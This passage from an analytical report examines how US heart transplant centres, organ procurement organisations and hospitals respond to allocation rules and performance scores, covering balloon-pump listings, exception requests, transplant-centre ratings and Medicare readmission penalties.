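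The rules added haemodynamic criteria, which set thresholds for blood flow and pressure, to keep balloon pumps for patients who needed them. The definition of shock requires a cardiac index below 2.0, meaning the heart pumps less than two litres a minute for each square metre of body surface. It also requires a systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg and a wedge pressure above 15 mmHg. Doctors measure wedge pressure with a catheter in the lung's arteries, and it rises when blood backs up behind a failing heart.

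The OPTN had been warned that this might not be enough. Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for the OPTN's board, recalls that people commenting on the plans in 2016 expected centres to use balloon pumps to gain status 2. A balloon pump is easier to insert than some devices that earn a lower status. The committee in charge made the criteria stricter but left the pump in status 2, because patients who had one were dying at about the same rate as others who would be in that status. Those death rates came from patients who received balloon pumps under the old rules, so they could not show who would receive the pumps once the rules changed.

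### How centres responded

*Intra-Aortic Balloon Pump Bridging to Heart Transplantation* (Huckaby, Seese and colleagues, 2020), which covers transplants between 2013 and 2019, reports that balloon-pump use rose from 7.0% to 24.9% of heart recipients. Carmack gives a rise from 13% to nearly 40%. The figures differ, but the share roughly tripled or more in both.

*Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) estimated how many patients should have reached the top statuses by applying the new rules to people who had joined the list before the change. In the first months, the share of candidates in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than this forecast. *Transplant Center Practices and the Survival Benefit of Organ Transplantation* (Parker, 2021), a doctoral dissertation, repeated the comparison over 15 months. It found that 25.5% of new candidates started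 in status 1 or 2, compared with the 7.0% expected if centres had gone on treating patients as before. Balloon pumps justified 462 of these listings, against a forecast of 99. Another 406 were exceptions, in which a centre requests a status whose criteria the patient doesn't meet.

The forecast was slightly too low because it moved everyone who had held status 1A by exception down to status 3. But there were only 91 such patients, and putting them all in the top two statuses would raise the forecast to about 9%. The candidates' recorded characteristics had barely changed. The gap between forecast and reality was wider in the second half of the period than in the first, so the response was not just a brief rush after the reform.

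Of the 96 centres, 91 listed significantly more patients in the top two statuses than forecast, and the excess ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points. Under the old rules, having several centres in the local area had predicted aggressive treatment, but after the reform it no longer did. Parker's explanation is that wider sharing of hearts brought competition to centres that had previously had little. Centres changed their practice most in areas where status 1A patients had been getting hearts quickly before the reform, perhaps to keep up that rate.

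Hospitals without a transplant programme are a useful comparison because they have no list position to gain. CTSNet's *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* summarises a study of patients admitted with shock caused by heart failure. Use of mechanical devices rose from 25% to 43% at transplant centres and did not change at the other hospitals. All these patients were in shock, so a device may have been good treatment for many of them, and transplant centres may take up new devices sooner than other hospitals. Still, medical opinion about devices is unlikely to have shifted in 2018 only at the hospitals that stood to gain from using them.

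James and Smith are less concerned about gaming because balloon-pump patients who received transplants after the reform had similar characteristics to those before it. But a balloon pump could already earn status 1A under the old rules, so the earlier group probably included overtreated patients too. Death rates on the waiting list are better evidence. After 2018, the rate for balloon-pump patients came to resemble that for status 3 patients, as one would expect if centres had begun giving the pump to people who were less ill.

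The new rules could also discourage the use of durable pumps. A patient who does well on one usually drops to status 4, so a doctor hoping for a quick transplant has a reason to choose a temporary device instead. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support devices* (2026) reports that the share of transplant recipients on a durable pump fell from 42.4% in 2019 to 19.8% in 2024. The OPTN intended part of this decline, because people with durable pumps now survive well and had been getting more priority than their risk justified.

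The reform achieved some of what the OPTN wanted. Deaths on the waiting list fell, and according to James and Smith the median wait dropped from 242 days to 78, although a larger supply of donor hearts probably helped. Gaming made the ranking less accurate than its designers had planned, but the old ranking had been gamed too.

### The 2023 amendment for balloon pumps and similar devices

When the OPTN's heart committee reviewed three years of results in 2022, balloon pumps accounted for nearly 45% of new status 2 listings. The committee considered moving the pump down to status 3. It decided against this because a balloon pump is cheap, quick to insert and the best treatment for some very sick people, who would have lost priority.

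Instead, in December 2023 the committee took the board an amendment requiring doctors to try inotropes first and show that the drugs have failed to stabilise the patient. This rule does not apply in emergencies, and after public comment the committee also exempted patients in whom inotropes cause dangerous heart rhythms. To keep a patient in status 2, the centre must show every 14 days that it has tried and failed to wean the patient off the device.

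The committee applied the same requirements to the Impella and other pumps that doctors insert through an artery, because it expected that centres would otherwise switch to these devices. It left out surgical devices such as the total artificial heart, reasoning that nobody would put a patient through such an operation just to gain priority. It judged that the manipulation cost, meaning the burden on a centre and its patient of changing an input, was already high enough to deter gaming.

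Analysts for the OPTN checked the amendment against 2,206 earlier balloon-pump listings. Depending on which records they used, between 65% and 83% showed no qualifying attempt at inotropes and would have failed the new test. Some of those pumps may still have been necessary, since doctors had no reason at the time to try inotropes first or to record an attempt. The amendment may also reduce balloon-pump listings by less than these figures suggest, because a centre can now give the drugs, record that they failed and then insert the pump.

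Results from later years don't isolate the amendment's effect. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support devices* reports that the share of recipients on a balloon pump at transplant fell from 37.8% in 2019 to 23.5% in 2024, while the share on an Impella rose from 4.2% to 35.3%. Someone monitoring only balloon pumps would have thought the problem was shrinking. The amendment treats the two devices alike, so it is unlikely to have caused the switch by itself. A newer version of the Impella was approved in 2019, and James and Smith report good results with it.

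An earlier amendment, from October 2022, changed the criteria for several complications of durable pumps and the rules for renewing a status. Kian and Lindblad (2025) report in *Amend Adult Heart Status Extension Requirements Two-Year Monitoring Report* that renewal forms for patients with a blood clot in the pump fell from 699 to 3. Much of that drop is an artefact, because each renewal now lasts 90 days instead of 14, so it is safer to count patients. The number who ever waited in status 3 because of a clot fell from 75 to 13, while the number who waited there because of reddened skin from a device infection rose from 68 to 135. These changes are almost the same size, which could mean that centres moved from one justification to the other, but the OPTN had rewritten the criteria for both, and nobody has shown that similar patients were involved.

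### Exceptions, and a review that comes too late

A centre can also ask for an exception, on the argument that its patient is as urgent as people who meet the criteria. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, describe the procedure:

1. The centre submits an application, and the patient gets the requested status immediately.
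2. The application goes to a regional review board. It takes a median of three days to arrive.
3. One board member has up to three days to vote, and if that member doesn't, an alternate has four more. The other members then vote, and the majority decides.
4. If the board says no, the centre can accept the decision or appeal, first to the board and then to the OPTN's heart committee. The patient keeps the requested status during the appeal.

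The 2018 reform was supposed to make exceptions rarer. It also sent each application to a board outside the centre's own region, so that centres would not judge rivals for the same hearts. But *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* (Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of heart transplants going to patients with an exception rose from 10.0% before the reform to 32.3% after it.

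Ahn and colleagues followed all adults who joined the list between October 2018 and May 2025. Centres requested exceptions for 11,508 of them, and the boards approved 96.9% of the applications. Some centres requested exceptions for none of their patients and others for all of them. Of the patients with requests, 3,007 (26.1%) received a transplant before the board had received the application. If the boards took three days to decide after receiving an application, nearly 5,000 patients received a transplant before a decision.

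The boards denied the exception requests of 174 people who had already received their hearts. Of these patients, 86 had received their hearts in status 2. Without the exception, 43 of the 86 would have been in status 4 and 24 in status 6, the lowest status for active candidates.

For 163 of these hearts, the researchers could work out who else might have received an offer, and they counted 11,374 candidates. Each heart could go to only one person, so at most 163 of these candidates missed out on a heart they would otherwise have received. Within six weeks, about a third of the overtaken candidates had received a transplant, and 1.4% had died or become too ill for one.

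The more serious weakness is that the procedure gives centres little reason to limit their exception requests. Nearly every request succeeds, and a refusal that comes after the transplant cannot undo it. Centres that transplant patients whose exceptions the board has denied must be reported to the OPTN's heart committee, and serious cases can lead to probation. However, Ahn and colleagues found no public data on whether any of the 174 cases had consequences.

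The best argument for granting the status before review is that urgent patients might die while a board deliberates. Ahn and colleagues reply that only 1.1% of patients died or became too ill before the application arrived. This evidence is weaker than it looks because these patients already had the higher status, and many had quickly received a heart. Liver transplants provide more persuasive evidence. In 2019 the OPTN set up a national board that reviews liver exceptions before they take effect. Decisions became faster and approvals less common, and deaths on the waiting list did not increase.

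### The US Candidate Risk Score

Ahn and colleagues suggest checking exception requests against the US Candidate Risk Score (US-CRS). The score, from 1 to 50, predicts a patient's risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant. Most of the inputs are blood tests. Bilirubin and albumin reflect liver function, among other things, and the estimated filtration rate reflects kidney function. The heart releases natriuretic peptide when under strain, and sodium often falls in severe heart failure. The score also includes whether the patient has a durable pump in the left side of the heart, ECMO, or a temporary pump that requires surgery.

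The US-CRS score leaves out balloon pumps, the Impella and inotropes. Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, report that the developers tested 46 possible predictors, including inotrope use and measurements of blood flow. They also report that adding the blood-flow measurements did not make the final score more accurate. If that holds up, the 2018 rules sort patients partly by facts that a centre can easily influence and that add little to the prediction.

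Fatma and colleagues calculated the score for patients in the top two statuses, using data from 2019 to 2022. A score of 40 or more places a patient in roughly the riskiest fifth of the group on which the developers built the model.

| | Median score | Score of 40 or more | Score below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status 1, standard criteria | 50 | 98.2% | 0% |
| Status 1, exception | 45 | 66.9% | 10.7% |
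| Status 2, standard criteria | 46 | 80.8% | 3.5% |
| Status 2, exception | 42 | 58.7% | 10.8% |

Most patients with exceptions were therefore at high risk, but a sizeable minority were not, and about one in ten had a very low score for someone near the top of the list.

The comparison within status 1 is not quite fair to the exceptions. Of the patients who met the standard criteria, 72% were on ECMO, which both qualified them for the status and added points to their scores. Only 5% of the patients with exceptions were on it. In status 2, most patients who met the standard criteria had a balloon pump or an Impella-type device, and neither counts towards the score, so the gap of 22 percentage points there is better evidence that exceptions go to healthier people.

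The score is often wrong. Given two high-status exception patients, one who died and one who did not, it would rank the patient who died as riskier about 68% of the time. The figure was 72% for patients who met the standard criteria, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The defence of clinical judgement

Doctors can reply that the rules are crude and that raising a patient's status sometimes corrects them. According to Cardiovascular Business, Parker and colleagues accepted in 2018 that a long wait might be more dangerous for a particular patient than unnecessary treatment. Two cardiologists who commented on the study thought that doctors rarely set out to cheat, but that people allow themselves a "personal fudge factor". Parker's dissertation likewise allows that exceptions might show either gaming or "effective advocacy" for patients whom overly strict criteria had shut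 out.

The scores support this defence. Most exceptions in the top two statuses went to people at high risk, and in status 3, patients with exceptions had a median score of 38, compared with 26 for those who met the standard criteria. Abolishing exceptions would hurt these patients. Fatma and colleagues warn that they did not test how well the score works for some smaller groups, such as people with rarer forms of heart muscle disease, so a low score doesn't prove that a request was unjustified.

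Other requests seem to be more about fairness than urgency. Suitable hearts take longer to find for patients who have blood type O, are very large, or have immune systems that would reject most donors. Many doctors also think the rules are too hard on people with durable pumps. These complaints are reasonable, and they show up in the denied requests. Among patients with a denied request, 56% had blood type O and 61% had a durable pump, compared with 47% for each among the other exception patients. But a status is supposed to measure the danger of dying soon. Fatma and colleagues would give hard-to-match patients extra points, so that doctors would not have to describe a disadvantage as an emergency.

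Clinical judgement is a much less convincing explanation for the differences between centres. If doctors were only correcting the rules, similar patients should get similar corrections wherever they are treated. But potential overtreatment was 13 times as common in one quarter of centres as in another, it rose with competition, and adjusting for illness made little difference. In studies cited by Fatma and colleagues, exception patients in the top two statuses had a 24% to 61% lower risk of death than other patients in the same status. Golbus and colleagues found a lower risk in status 1 that disappeared once they adjusted fully for patients' recorded characteristics. This suggests that exception patients died less often because they were less ill, which does little to support the claim that doctors were correcting the rules.

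Doctors are right to be loyal to their own patients, but they don't see the stranger who is next on the waiting list. In 2018 the OPTN's ethics committee said that escalating treatment solely to gain priority was unethical. But a rule about motives is hard to enforce when almost any single decision has a plausible medical reason.

### What centres could still game

If the US-CRS replaced the statuses, a centre could no longer raise a patient's rank just by inserting a balloon pump. The pump might even lower the patient's rank, because better blood flow can improve kidney and liver values. That would remove the reward for unnecessary devices, but it would also slightly penalise effective treatment. Doctors might be tempted to delay treatment until after the next blood test, much as German liver specialists described leaving failing kidneys untreated for a while. Centres would also choose when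 to draw blood. Ahn and colleagues note that a patient's status already depends heavily on when the centre takes measurements.

The devices that remain in the score are a more obvious target for gaming. Fatma and colleagues describe the input as whether the patient has ever used ECMO or one of the temporary surgical pumps, so even brief use might count. ECMO is dangerous enough to deter most doctors from using it just to raise a patient's priority. In older studies that James and Smith review, 27% to 34% of patients who went from ECMO to a transplant died within 30 days.

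That deterrent may be weakening. Patients on ECMO have qualified for the highest status since 2018, and in one comparison of the years before and after the reform, the share of heart recipients who were on ECMO before their transplant rose from 1% to 4%. Their death rate within 180 days of the transplant fell from 28.6% to 8.4%. Shorter waits on the machine probably explain some of the improvement, but James and Smith suggest that doctors may also now use ECMO for less ill patients to improve their chances of getting a heart.

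## Performance scores for transplant centres and organ procurement organisations

Centres that exaggerate a patient's illness do so to obtain an organ. After the transplant, the centre is judged by how the patient fares. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) scores every American transplant programme (one hospital's transplants of one kind of organ) under a federal contract and publishes the scores each January and July.

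### How the registry rates a programme

The registry's website rates programmes on survival on the waiting list, how quickly patients get a transplant, and whether the new organ still works after a year. Kidney programmes have no public rating for waiting-list survival because, the registry explains, doctors outside the programme often look after the candidates. The registry adjusts these measures for risk, using models fitted to national data.

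SRTR's *Technical Methods for the Program-Specific Reports* (2026) gives the formula for failed transplants:

ratio = (observed failures + 2) / (expected failures + 2)

Adding 2 to both the observed and expected numbers of failures keeps small programmes from getting extreme scores by luck. A programme with three failures when one was expected gets a ratio of 1.67 instead of 3. The registry converts the ratio and its margin of error into a public rating from 1 to 5, using the method in SRTR's *Calculating the 5-tier Assessments*. A small programme with no failures may get only a 4, because a few successes are weak evidence of good care.

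A committee of the OPTN decides separately which programmes to investigate. Until December 2021 it looked only at patient and organ survival one year after transplant. According to UNOS (2025), the organisation that has long run the network, the committee then adopted four measures: deaths before transplant, the share of organ offers a programme accepts, organ survival at 90 days, and organ survival at one year among patients who got past 90 days.

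According to SRTR's *For Transplant Center Professionals*, the committee used to investigate an adult programme if its true failure ratio was more likely than not to exceed 1.75, but raised that threshold to 2.25 in March 2025. Under the registry's formula, a programme with 10 expected failures now comes under review at 26 failures instead of 20. The OPTN proposed the change to remove a barrier to doing more transplants.

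Poor scores once had harsher consequences. In 2007 Medicare, which pays for most kidney transplants, made survival a condition of certification. Adler and Axelrod (2016), in *Regulations’ Impact on Donor and Recipient Selection for Liver Transplantation*, explain that Medicare flagged a programme if its deaths or organ failures were more than 1.5 times the expected number and more than three above it, and the excess was unlikely to be due to chance. A flagged programme could lose its certification. Private insurers used similar data to choose hospitals, and other doctors often stopped referring patients to a programme with a citation. Medicare dropped the survival requirement for renewing certification in 2019, but most research on how centres respond comes from the years when it applied.

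### What a centre gains by refusing a patient

Suppose that 12 of a centre's transplants fail within a year and the model predicted 10. Ignoring the 2 that the registry adds to both numbers, the ratio is 12/10, or 1.20. Suppose instead that the centre had turned down two of those patients. Each had a predicted failure risk of 30%, but the surgeons had noticed something that the model does not include and rightly expected both transplants to fail. Without these patients, the centre has 10 failures, and the predicted number falls by only 0.6, to 9.4. The ratio drops to 1.06, although the centre's surgery is no better.

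The centre gains only because it can tell that the two patients are riskier than the model estimates. If the 30% estimates had been right, refusing the patients would have removed 0.6 failures, on average, from both numbers. The ratio would then have been 11.4/9.4, or 1.21, slightly worse than before. Avoiding patients with high estimated risk therefore doesn't help a centre unless their actual risk is higher still, which surgeons can often recognise. Adler and Axelrod point out that the national data do not capture how healthy a patient's heart is or how much fat a donor liver contains.

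Refusing a patient whose transplant is sure to fail is good medicine, because the organ can go to someone else. The incentive harms patients whose transplants might succeed. If the two patients each had a 50% risk of failure, refusing them would still lower the ratio, to 11/9.4, or 1.17, although a 50% chance of success is well worth taking for someone who will soon die without a transplant.

### Do centres refuse risky patients and organs?

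Centres can track their own ratio between reports because the registry publishes its model. Surgeons told Ng that they began doing this when the Medicare rule came in (*Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers*, 2024). Ng reconstructed the running ratio of deaths at American kidney centres from 2003 to 2012 and examined how they responded to kidney offers. Centres with a ratio below 0.5 served as the comparison group because they were at little risk of crossing the threshold of 1.5.

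After the rule took effect, centres became less willing to accept kidneys as their ratio approached the threshold. At a ratio of 1.5, centres were 6.1 percentage points less likely to accept an offer than they would otherwise have been, a drop of 22% relative to the average. Centres with ratios between about 0.6 and 1.2 cut back more on risky combinations of patient and kidney than on safe ones. Centres nearer the threshold turned down safe combinations almost as readily as risky ones.

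Small centres cut back more than large ones, perhaps because a single death affects their ratio more. One more death raises the ratio by 0.5 at a centre with two expected deaths, compared with 0.05 at a centre with twenty. Patients seldom find out about such decisions because a centre can decline a kidney on a patient's behalf without telling them.

Ng found little change in deaths within a year of a patient's first kidney offer. The share of kidneys that went unused was also fairly stable, so Ng concludes that the refused kidneys mostly went to patients further down the list, at centres not worried about their ratio. If so, the rule changed who got a kidney more than how many people did. But a year is a short time to look for harm, because dialysis can keep a patient alive while they wait for another offer.

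In an earlier study of kidney transplants from 2001 to 2010, White, Zinsser and colleagues (2015) found that the average risk of failure had risen as recipients became older and heavier. The trends did not suggest that the Medicare rule had systematically reduced borderline patients' opportunities for a transplant or the use of riskier kidneys.

But their figures for groups of programmes fit Ng's account. Between 2006 and 2011, programmes that repeatedly failed Medicare's standard cut their yearly transplants by 766, or 38%, and their use of kidneys from older or less healthy donors fell by 55%. Programmes that met the standard did 638 more transplants, or 6%. National averages can therefore look reassuring while the centres under pressure become much more cautious. Some of the decline may have been desirable, since the rule was meant to restrain programmes with poor results.

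*Effects of High-Risk Kidneys on Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Program Quality* (2016), by Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues at the registry, tested the common belief that using high-risk kidneys damages a programme's rating. (The lead author is not the Snyder who studied intensive-care beds.) When the researchers removed those kidneys from the June 2015 evaluations, exactly the same programmes still looked poor, because they also had bad results with safer kidneys. The researchers also estimated that using more kidneys like the ones programmes were discarding would not harm their evaluations.

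These results are expected, because the model already adjusts for recorded risk. They are less reassuring about kidneys that surgeons refused. The researchers could observe outcomes only for kidneys that surgeons used, and a discarded kidney with the same recorded risk may have had other faults that a surgeon could see. In slides on the work, SRTR acknowledges that risks outside the model may still discourage centres. Even if the rating is fair, surgeons who wrongly believe that risky kidneys will hurt their score may refuse them, and their patients then lose a chance of a transplant.

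Medicare officials argued that the 2007 rule worked. Adler and Axelrod cite the officials' figures for 15 kidney centres that signed improvement agreements after failing the standard. Over two years, the centres' average ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 2.05 to 1.17. Some of this improvement was probably real, because the agreements required hospitals to put more resources into transplantation. But Medicare had selected these centres when their results were unusually bad, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. The centres could also have lowered their ratios by choosing patients more carefully.

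Competition for patients can work against such caution. According to Adler and Axelrod, centres in more competitive areas tend to operate on sicker patients and accept lower-quality livers because they need to keep up their number of transplants. Competition may therefore make liver centres more willing to help risky patients, although it also seems to have encouraged centres to overuse intensive care and heart devices.

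The OPTN now also penalises programmes that refuse too many offers. Since 2023 it has investigated adult programmes that probably accept less than 30% of the offers they would be expected to accept. The standard is lenient, and the calculation includes only organs that some centre eventually accepted, so a usable kidney that every centre turns down is wasted without lowering any centre's score.

### Removing patients from the waiting list

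A centre can also avoid a risky transplant by taking the patient off the waiting list. Natasha Dolgin and colleagues examined the records of 90,765 adults on the waiting lists of 102 liver centres between 2002 and 2012, according to KFF Health News' *Study Suggests Federal Standard May Be Thwarting Some Transplant Patients*. Pharmacy Times' *Sickest of Liver Transplant Patients Increasingly Excluded from Waiting Lists* reports that removals of patients as too sick or medically unsuitable rose 16% immediately after the Medicare rule took effect. Removals then kept rising by 3% a quarter. Centres removed one such patient for every nine transplants before the rule and one for every five afterwards.

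UMass Medical School (2016) counts 2,311 removals in the five years before the rule and 4,300 between mid-2007 and 2012. The timing suggests the rule had an effect. But it applied to every centre at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against, and other changes in liver disease or medical practice could explain part of the increase. Doctors also don't share a definition of "too sick to transplant", so nobody can say how many removals were mistakes.

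Survival among liver recipients did not improve, as it should have if centres were removing the patients with the worst prospects. Either the removed patients were not much riskier than those who stayed, or something else was making transplants riskier at the same time. The first possibility is more troubling because it would mean that some people lost their chance of a liver with no benefit to the centre's results.

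The current ratings count deaths on the waiting list, which the 2007 rule did not. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that this gives centres a reason to remove patients who are about to die, so that the deaths don't appear in their results. They report that about 20% of heart candidates between 2010 and 2024 left the list for reasons other than transplant or death. Centres recorded more than a third of these patients as too sick and nearly a third only as "Other".

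The registry has largely stopped centres from keeping deaths out of their scores by taking dying patients off the waiting list. It follows patients after a centre removes them, checks Medicare and other federal records for deaths, and counts those deaths against the centre. The exceptions are patients who transfer to another programme and patients removed because they have recovered, whom the registry follows for only 60 days.

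Removing a patient from the waiting list could still improve a centre's rating for how quickly patients get a transplant, because for that rating the registry stops counting a patient's waiting time at removal. As with refusing patients, the centre would gain only if it knew that the patient was less likely to get an organ than the model predicted. A centre can also choose not to list a risky patient. The registry receives no data on patients who are never listed, so it can't measure how often this happens.

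A centre could also raise its transplant rate by listing some patients late. If a patient has a friend or relative willing to donate a kidney, the centre could wait to list them until shortly before the operation, which would add a transplant to its total but hardly any waiting time. In 2019 the registry's committee judged this rate "potentially gameable" (SRTR, 2019), and the public rating now uses only transplants from deceased donors. To discourage centres from leaving out unfavourable facts, the registry's models use the lowest-risk value when information is missing, which lowers the expected number of failures.

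### Reporting dates and the one-year mark

Centres send their data to the registry by deadlines in April and October. Anagnostides and colleagues looked for signs that heart centres avoid risk just before a deadline and accept more of it afterwards. In data from 2010 to 2024, they found a statistically significant rise in transplants and in the acceptance of offers in May. The change was small, and centres accepted fewer than 1% of offers throughout the year. The researchers caution that the supply of hearts changes with the seasons and that fewer surgeons are available during holidays, though they saw no clear medical reason for the increase in May.

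The registry's timetable makes deadline gaming a less likely explanation for the rise in May. The July 2026 reports use data available at the end of April 2026, but their one-year survival figures cover transplants only up to June 2025. Hearts transplanted in April and May of the same year enter those figures in the same report, so postponing a risky operation from April to May would not protect a centre's survival rating. Some centres may misunderstand the timetable, but the rise is weak evidence that they game it.

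The one-year survival measure counts a patient's death as a failure only if it happens within a year of the transplant, which gives doctors a reason to keep patients alive until the year is over. This seems to have affected the care of a man who received a heart at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey in September 2018, suffered brain damage and never woke up. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica published details of recorded staff meetings about him. The programme's director wanted to keep him alive until at least the end of June, and to wait until the first anniversary of the operation before discussing palliative care with his family, fearing that another death would endanger the programme and therefore future patients.

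If the man's doctors continued treatment for the sake of the statistics, this was especially disturbing because it also kept his family from making an informed choice. Medicare's inspectors later found that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", their most serious category, citing its failure to correct problems after earlier patients were harmed. That finding supports concerns about safety at the hospital but does not show how often survival statistics influenced treatment there or elsewhere.

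### How Medicare judges organ procurement organisations

Organ procurement organisations are nonprofit groups that arrange organ donation and offer the organs to transplant centres. Each has a monopoly in its area, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) notes that hospitals must work with the local organisation even if Medicare considers it unsafe. Medicare used to judge the organisations using their own counts of deaths that could have led to donation, so an organisation could look better by reporting fewer of them.

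A rule that Medicare issued in 2020 closed off this kind of falsification by counting potential donors from death certificates. These are people aged 75 or younger who die in hospital of causes that don't rule out donation. The rule has two measures:

donation rate = donors / potential donors

transplantation rate = organs transplanted / potential donors

Medicare then sorts the organisations into three tiers, allowing for chance. Those in the top quarter on both measures keep their areas. Those that reach the median on both, but not the top quarter, must compete to keep theirs. Any organisation below the median on either measure loses its certification. The Federation of American Scientists supports the rule as a way to hold the organisations to account with objective data.

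The numerators were easier to influence. A 2004 law meant to encourage diabetes research requires Medicare to count pancreases used for research or for transplants of insulin-producing cells. Under the 2020 rule, a pancreas sent to researchers therefore counts as a transplanted organ, and someone who provides only that pancreas counts as a donor. After Medicare adopted the rule, organisations recovered several times as many pancreases for research, while the number of pancreas transplants stayed roughly flat.

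Some of those pancreases may have led to useful research, and the law explicitly rewards organisations for providing them. But the measure was supposed to show how well the organisations supplied organs to patients, and research pancreases do not go to patients. They are also relatively easy to provide, because they do not have to be healthy enough to transplant and no centre has to accept them. Medicare later emphasised that a pancreas counts only if researchers use it.

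### Skipping the waiting list

Procurement organisations normally offer an organ to patients in the order of the waiting list. If they think the organ might otherwise be wasted, they can offer it directly to a centre whose patients are further down the list. This used to happen in about 1% of cases. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, the share of kidneys allocated out of sequence rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023, when the share for all organs was about 19%. They attribute the rise to closer monitoring of wasted organs since 2021.

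The organisations say that skipping the list saves organs. According to Ng, a kidney becomes unusable after 24 to 36 hours, and a centre has an hour to decide on an offer. If many centres refuse, an organisation may do better to call a surgeon known to accept difficult kidneys. On this account, the organisations are partly responding to cautious transplant centres, and a patient who would otherwise have received no kidney gets a transplant.

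Anagnostides and colleagues doubt that the organisations need so much freedom, because the number of discarded organs rose over the same period. The objection is reasonable, but the 2020 rule also encouraged organisations to recover organs from more donors, including some whose organs were hard to place. Discards might have risen even further if the organisations had always followed the list. The researchers also suspect that some organisations skip the list to save effort or to favour centres they have close ties to, and they cite evidence that skipping the list tends to benefit wealthier patients.

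Skipping the list is not necessarily gaming. If it saves an organ that would have gone to waste, the transplantation rate rises because one more patient gets a transplant, which is what Medicare wants. If another patient would have received the organ anyway, the rate stays the same. But an organisation gets the same credit whoever receives the organ, so passing over the people at the top of the list does not lower its rate.

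Forms of oversight other than performance scores can reduce out-of-sequence organ allocation. Federal officials began scrutinising the practice in 2025, and the share of organs allocated out of sequence fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. In September 2026, *DOJ opens fraud investigation into three organ donation groups* (Crilly, 2026) reported that the Justice Department was investigating groups in California, Tennessee and New Mexico, though an investigation is not proof of wrongdoing.

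Such a rapid fall suggests that the organisations had often skipped the list when they had a choice. To know whether this saved organs, we would need to know how many were wasted once the organisations returned to the list. Anagnostides and colleagues propose that organisations skip the list only under fixed conditions, such as a limit on how long an organ has been without blood flow, and that they then offer the organ to every centre within a certain distance. Organisations could still act quickly to save a kidney, but they could no longer choose which surgeon to call.

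## Hospital readmission and mortality scores

Medicare judges ordinary hospitals much as the registry judges transplant programmes, by comparing their results with a model's predictions. Since October 2012, its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of going home. The programme began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. It now also covers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip and knee replacements, according to *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a page from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare.

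A readmission counts against the hospital that first treated the patient, even if the patient goes to a different hospital with a new complaint. Only some planned readmissions are exempt.

### How Medicare calculates the penalty

For each condition, CMS computes an excess readmission ratio:

excess readmission ratio = predicted readmissions / expected readmissions

HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), written for hospital finance managers, explains the two numbers. The expected number is how many of the hospital's patients would return if an average American hospital had treated them, given their ages and recorded illnesses. The predicted number is the hospital's own count after a statistical adjustment. This adjustment pulls small hospitals towards the average, as does the 2 that the transplant registry adds to its counts. The examples below leave out the adjustment.

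Gupta (2020), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, sets out the programme's original penalty formula:

penalty rate = sum over all conditions of [max(0, ratio − 1) × payments for the condition / all payments]

If heart failure accounts for 10% of a hospital's Medicare inpatient payments and the hospital's ratio for heart failure is 1.11, heart failure adds 1.1 percentage points to the penalty rate. Medicare deducts the total rate, capped at 3%, from its base payments for all the hospital's Medicare inpatients, whatever their illness. Since October 2018, CMS has compared each ratio with the median of a peer group instead of with 1. The peers are hospitals with a similar share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

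Few hospitals reach the cap, but the penalty for each extra readmission is steep. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, gives a simplified version of the formula in *The effects of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018). Each excess readmission costs the hospital the price of an initial admission divided by the national readmission rate. If one patient in five normally returns, the penalty is five times the price of an admission. A hospital above the threshold saves roughly the same amount whether it prevents one readmission or raises the model's predicted number of readmissions by one.

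HFMA reports that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals (83%) will lose an average of 0.48% of their payments in the payment year that began in October 2026. So many hospitals lose money because a good result for one condition can't offset a bad result for another. A hospital with an even and independent chance of beating the benchmark on each of six conditions would escape a penalty only one time in 64.

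### Recording more illness

Suppose 20 of a hospital's heart-failure patients are readmitted and the model's expected number is 18. The ratio is 20/18, or 1.11. If the patients' records had listed more of their other illnesses, such as diabetes or kidney disease, the expected number might have been 20. With the same 20 patients readmitted, the ratio would then be 1.00 and the penalty for heart failure would disappear.

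This advantage shrinks if every hospital does the same. The expected numbers describe average national performance, so across the country they must add up to about the actual number of readmissions. Suppose extra codes raise every hospital's expected readmissions by a ninth, as in the example. When CMS refits the model to the new records, each recorded illness predicts less additional risk than before. The expected number for the hospital in the example falls from 20 back to 18, and its ratio returns to 1.11.

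No hospital could safely stop, however. If a hospital had 18 readmissions against 18 expected and kept recording illnesses as before, the refitted model would predict only 16.2. The hospital's ratio would rise from 1.00 to 1.11 because other hospitals had changed their records. American liver centres were in a similar position when each used intensive-care beds to keep up with its rivals.

CMS limits what a hospital can gain in this way. Ody, Msall and colleagues explain in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019) that the model takes patients' other illnesses from claims for the 12 months before admission. It ignores many diagnoses that appear only during the stay. To raise its expected readmissions, a hospital would need to have recorded more illness when it treated the same patients earlier, and other doctors will have been treating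 some of them then.

### How much of the fall in readmissions was real?

The programme seemed to work well at first. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2019), a commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine, cites an early study in which the risk-adjusted readmission rate for the three original conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Rates fell most at the hospitals and for the conditions that the penalties covered.

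A trend over several years is more vulnerable to changes in coding than the readmission penalty. The penalty compares hospitals with one another in the same period, so a uniform rise in recorded illness largely cancels out. To measure a trend, researchers apply one model to all the years. If hospitals record more illness each year, expected readmissions rise, and the adjusted rate falls even if just as many patients return.

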